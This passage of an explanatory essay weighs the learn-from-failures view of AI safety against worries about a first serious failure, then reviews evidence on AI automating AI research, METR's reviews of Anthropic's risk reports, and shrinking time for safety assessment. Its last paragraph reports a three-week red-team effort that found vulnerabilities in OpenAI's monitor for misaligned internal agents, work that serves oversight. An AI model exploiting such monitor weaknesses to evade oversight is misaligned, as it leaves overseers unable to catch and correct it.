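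A more optimistic view is that safety has always come from finding faults in real use and repairing them. Airliners carried passengers before anyone had proved them safe, and they became safer as investigators studied each crash and manufacturers changed the designs. On this view, taking many small steps is a good plan mainly because it lets developers learn from each one, and an abstract argument about a future system is a poor guide to what will go wrong.

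This works when people can still act after a failure, as they could after the test failures of 2026. The optimists and Hubinger could agree about faults that are frequent, visible and limited in their effects. They would probably still disagree, much as Christiano and Yudkowsky do, about how well experience with such faults prepares people for the first serious fault in a much stronger system.

### How much of the work AI already does

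Most of the evidence about how far companies have automated their research comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. In April 2026, the company acknowledged that frontier models were helping to develop their successors.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an external review of that argument (METR, 2026). It cited its earlier research on the difficulty of getting calibrated answers from the kind of survey companies use to estimate how much AI helps their staff. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI could do all of it.

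Even partial automation of AI research could leave less time for safety assessment. If agents did 80% of the work almost instantly and people still did the other 20%, the research could go up to five times as fast. A generation of AI that once took a year to develop would then take about ten weeks, and staff would have to complete its safety assessment in that time.

In November, METR reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's August 2026 report, so outsiders now repeatedly examine at least one company's claims about automation. The systems that monitor the agents need the same scrutiny. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misalignment, and had found several new vulnerabilities.
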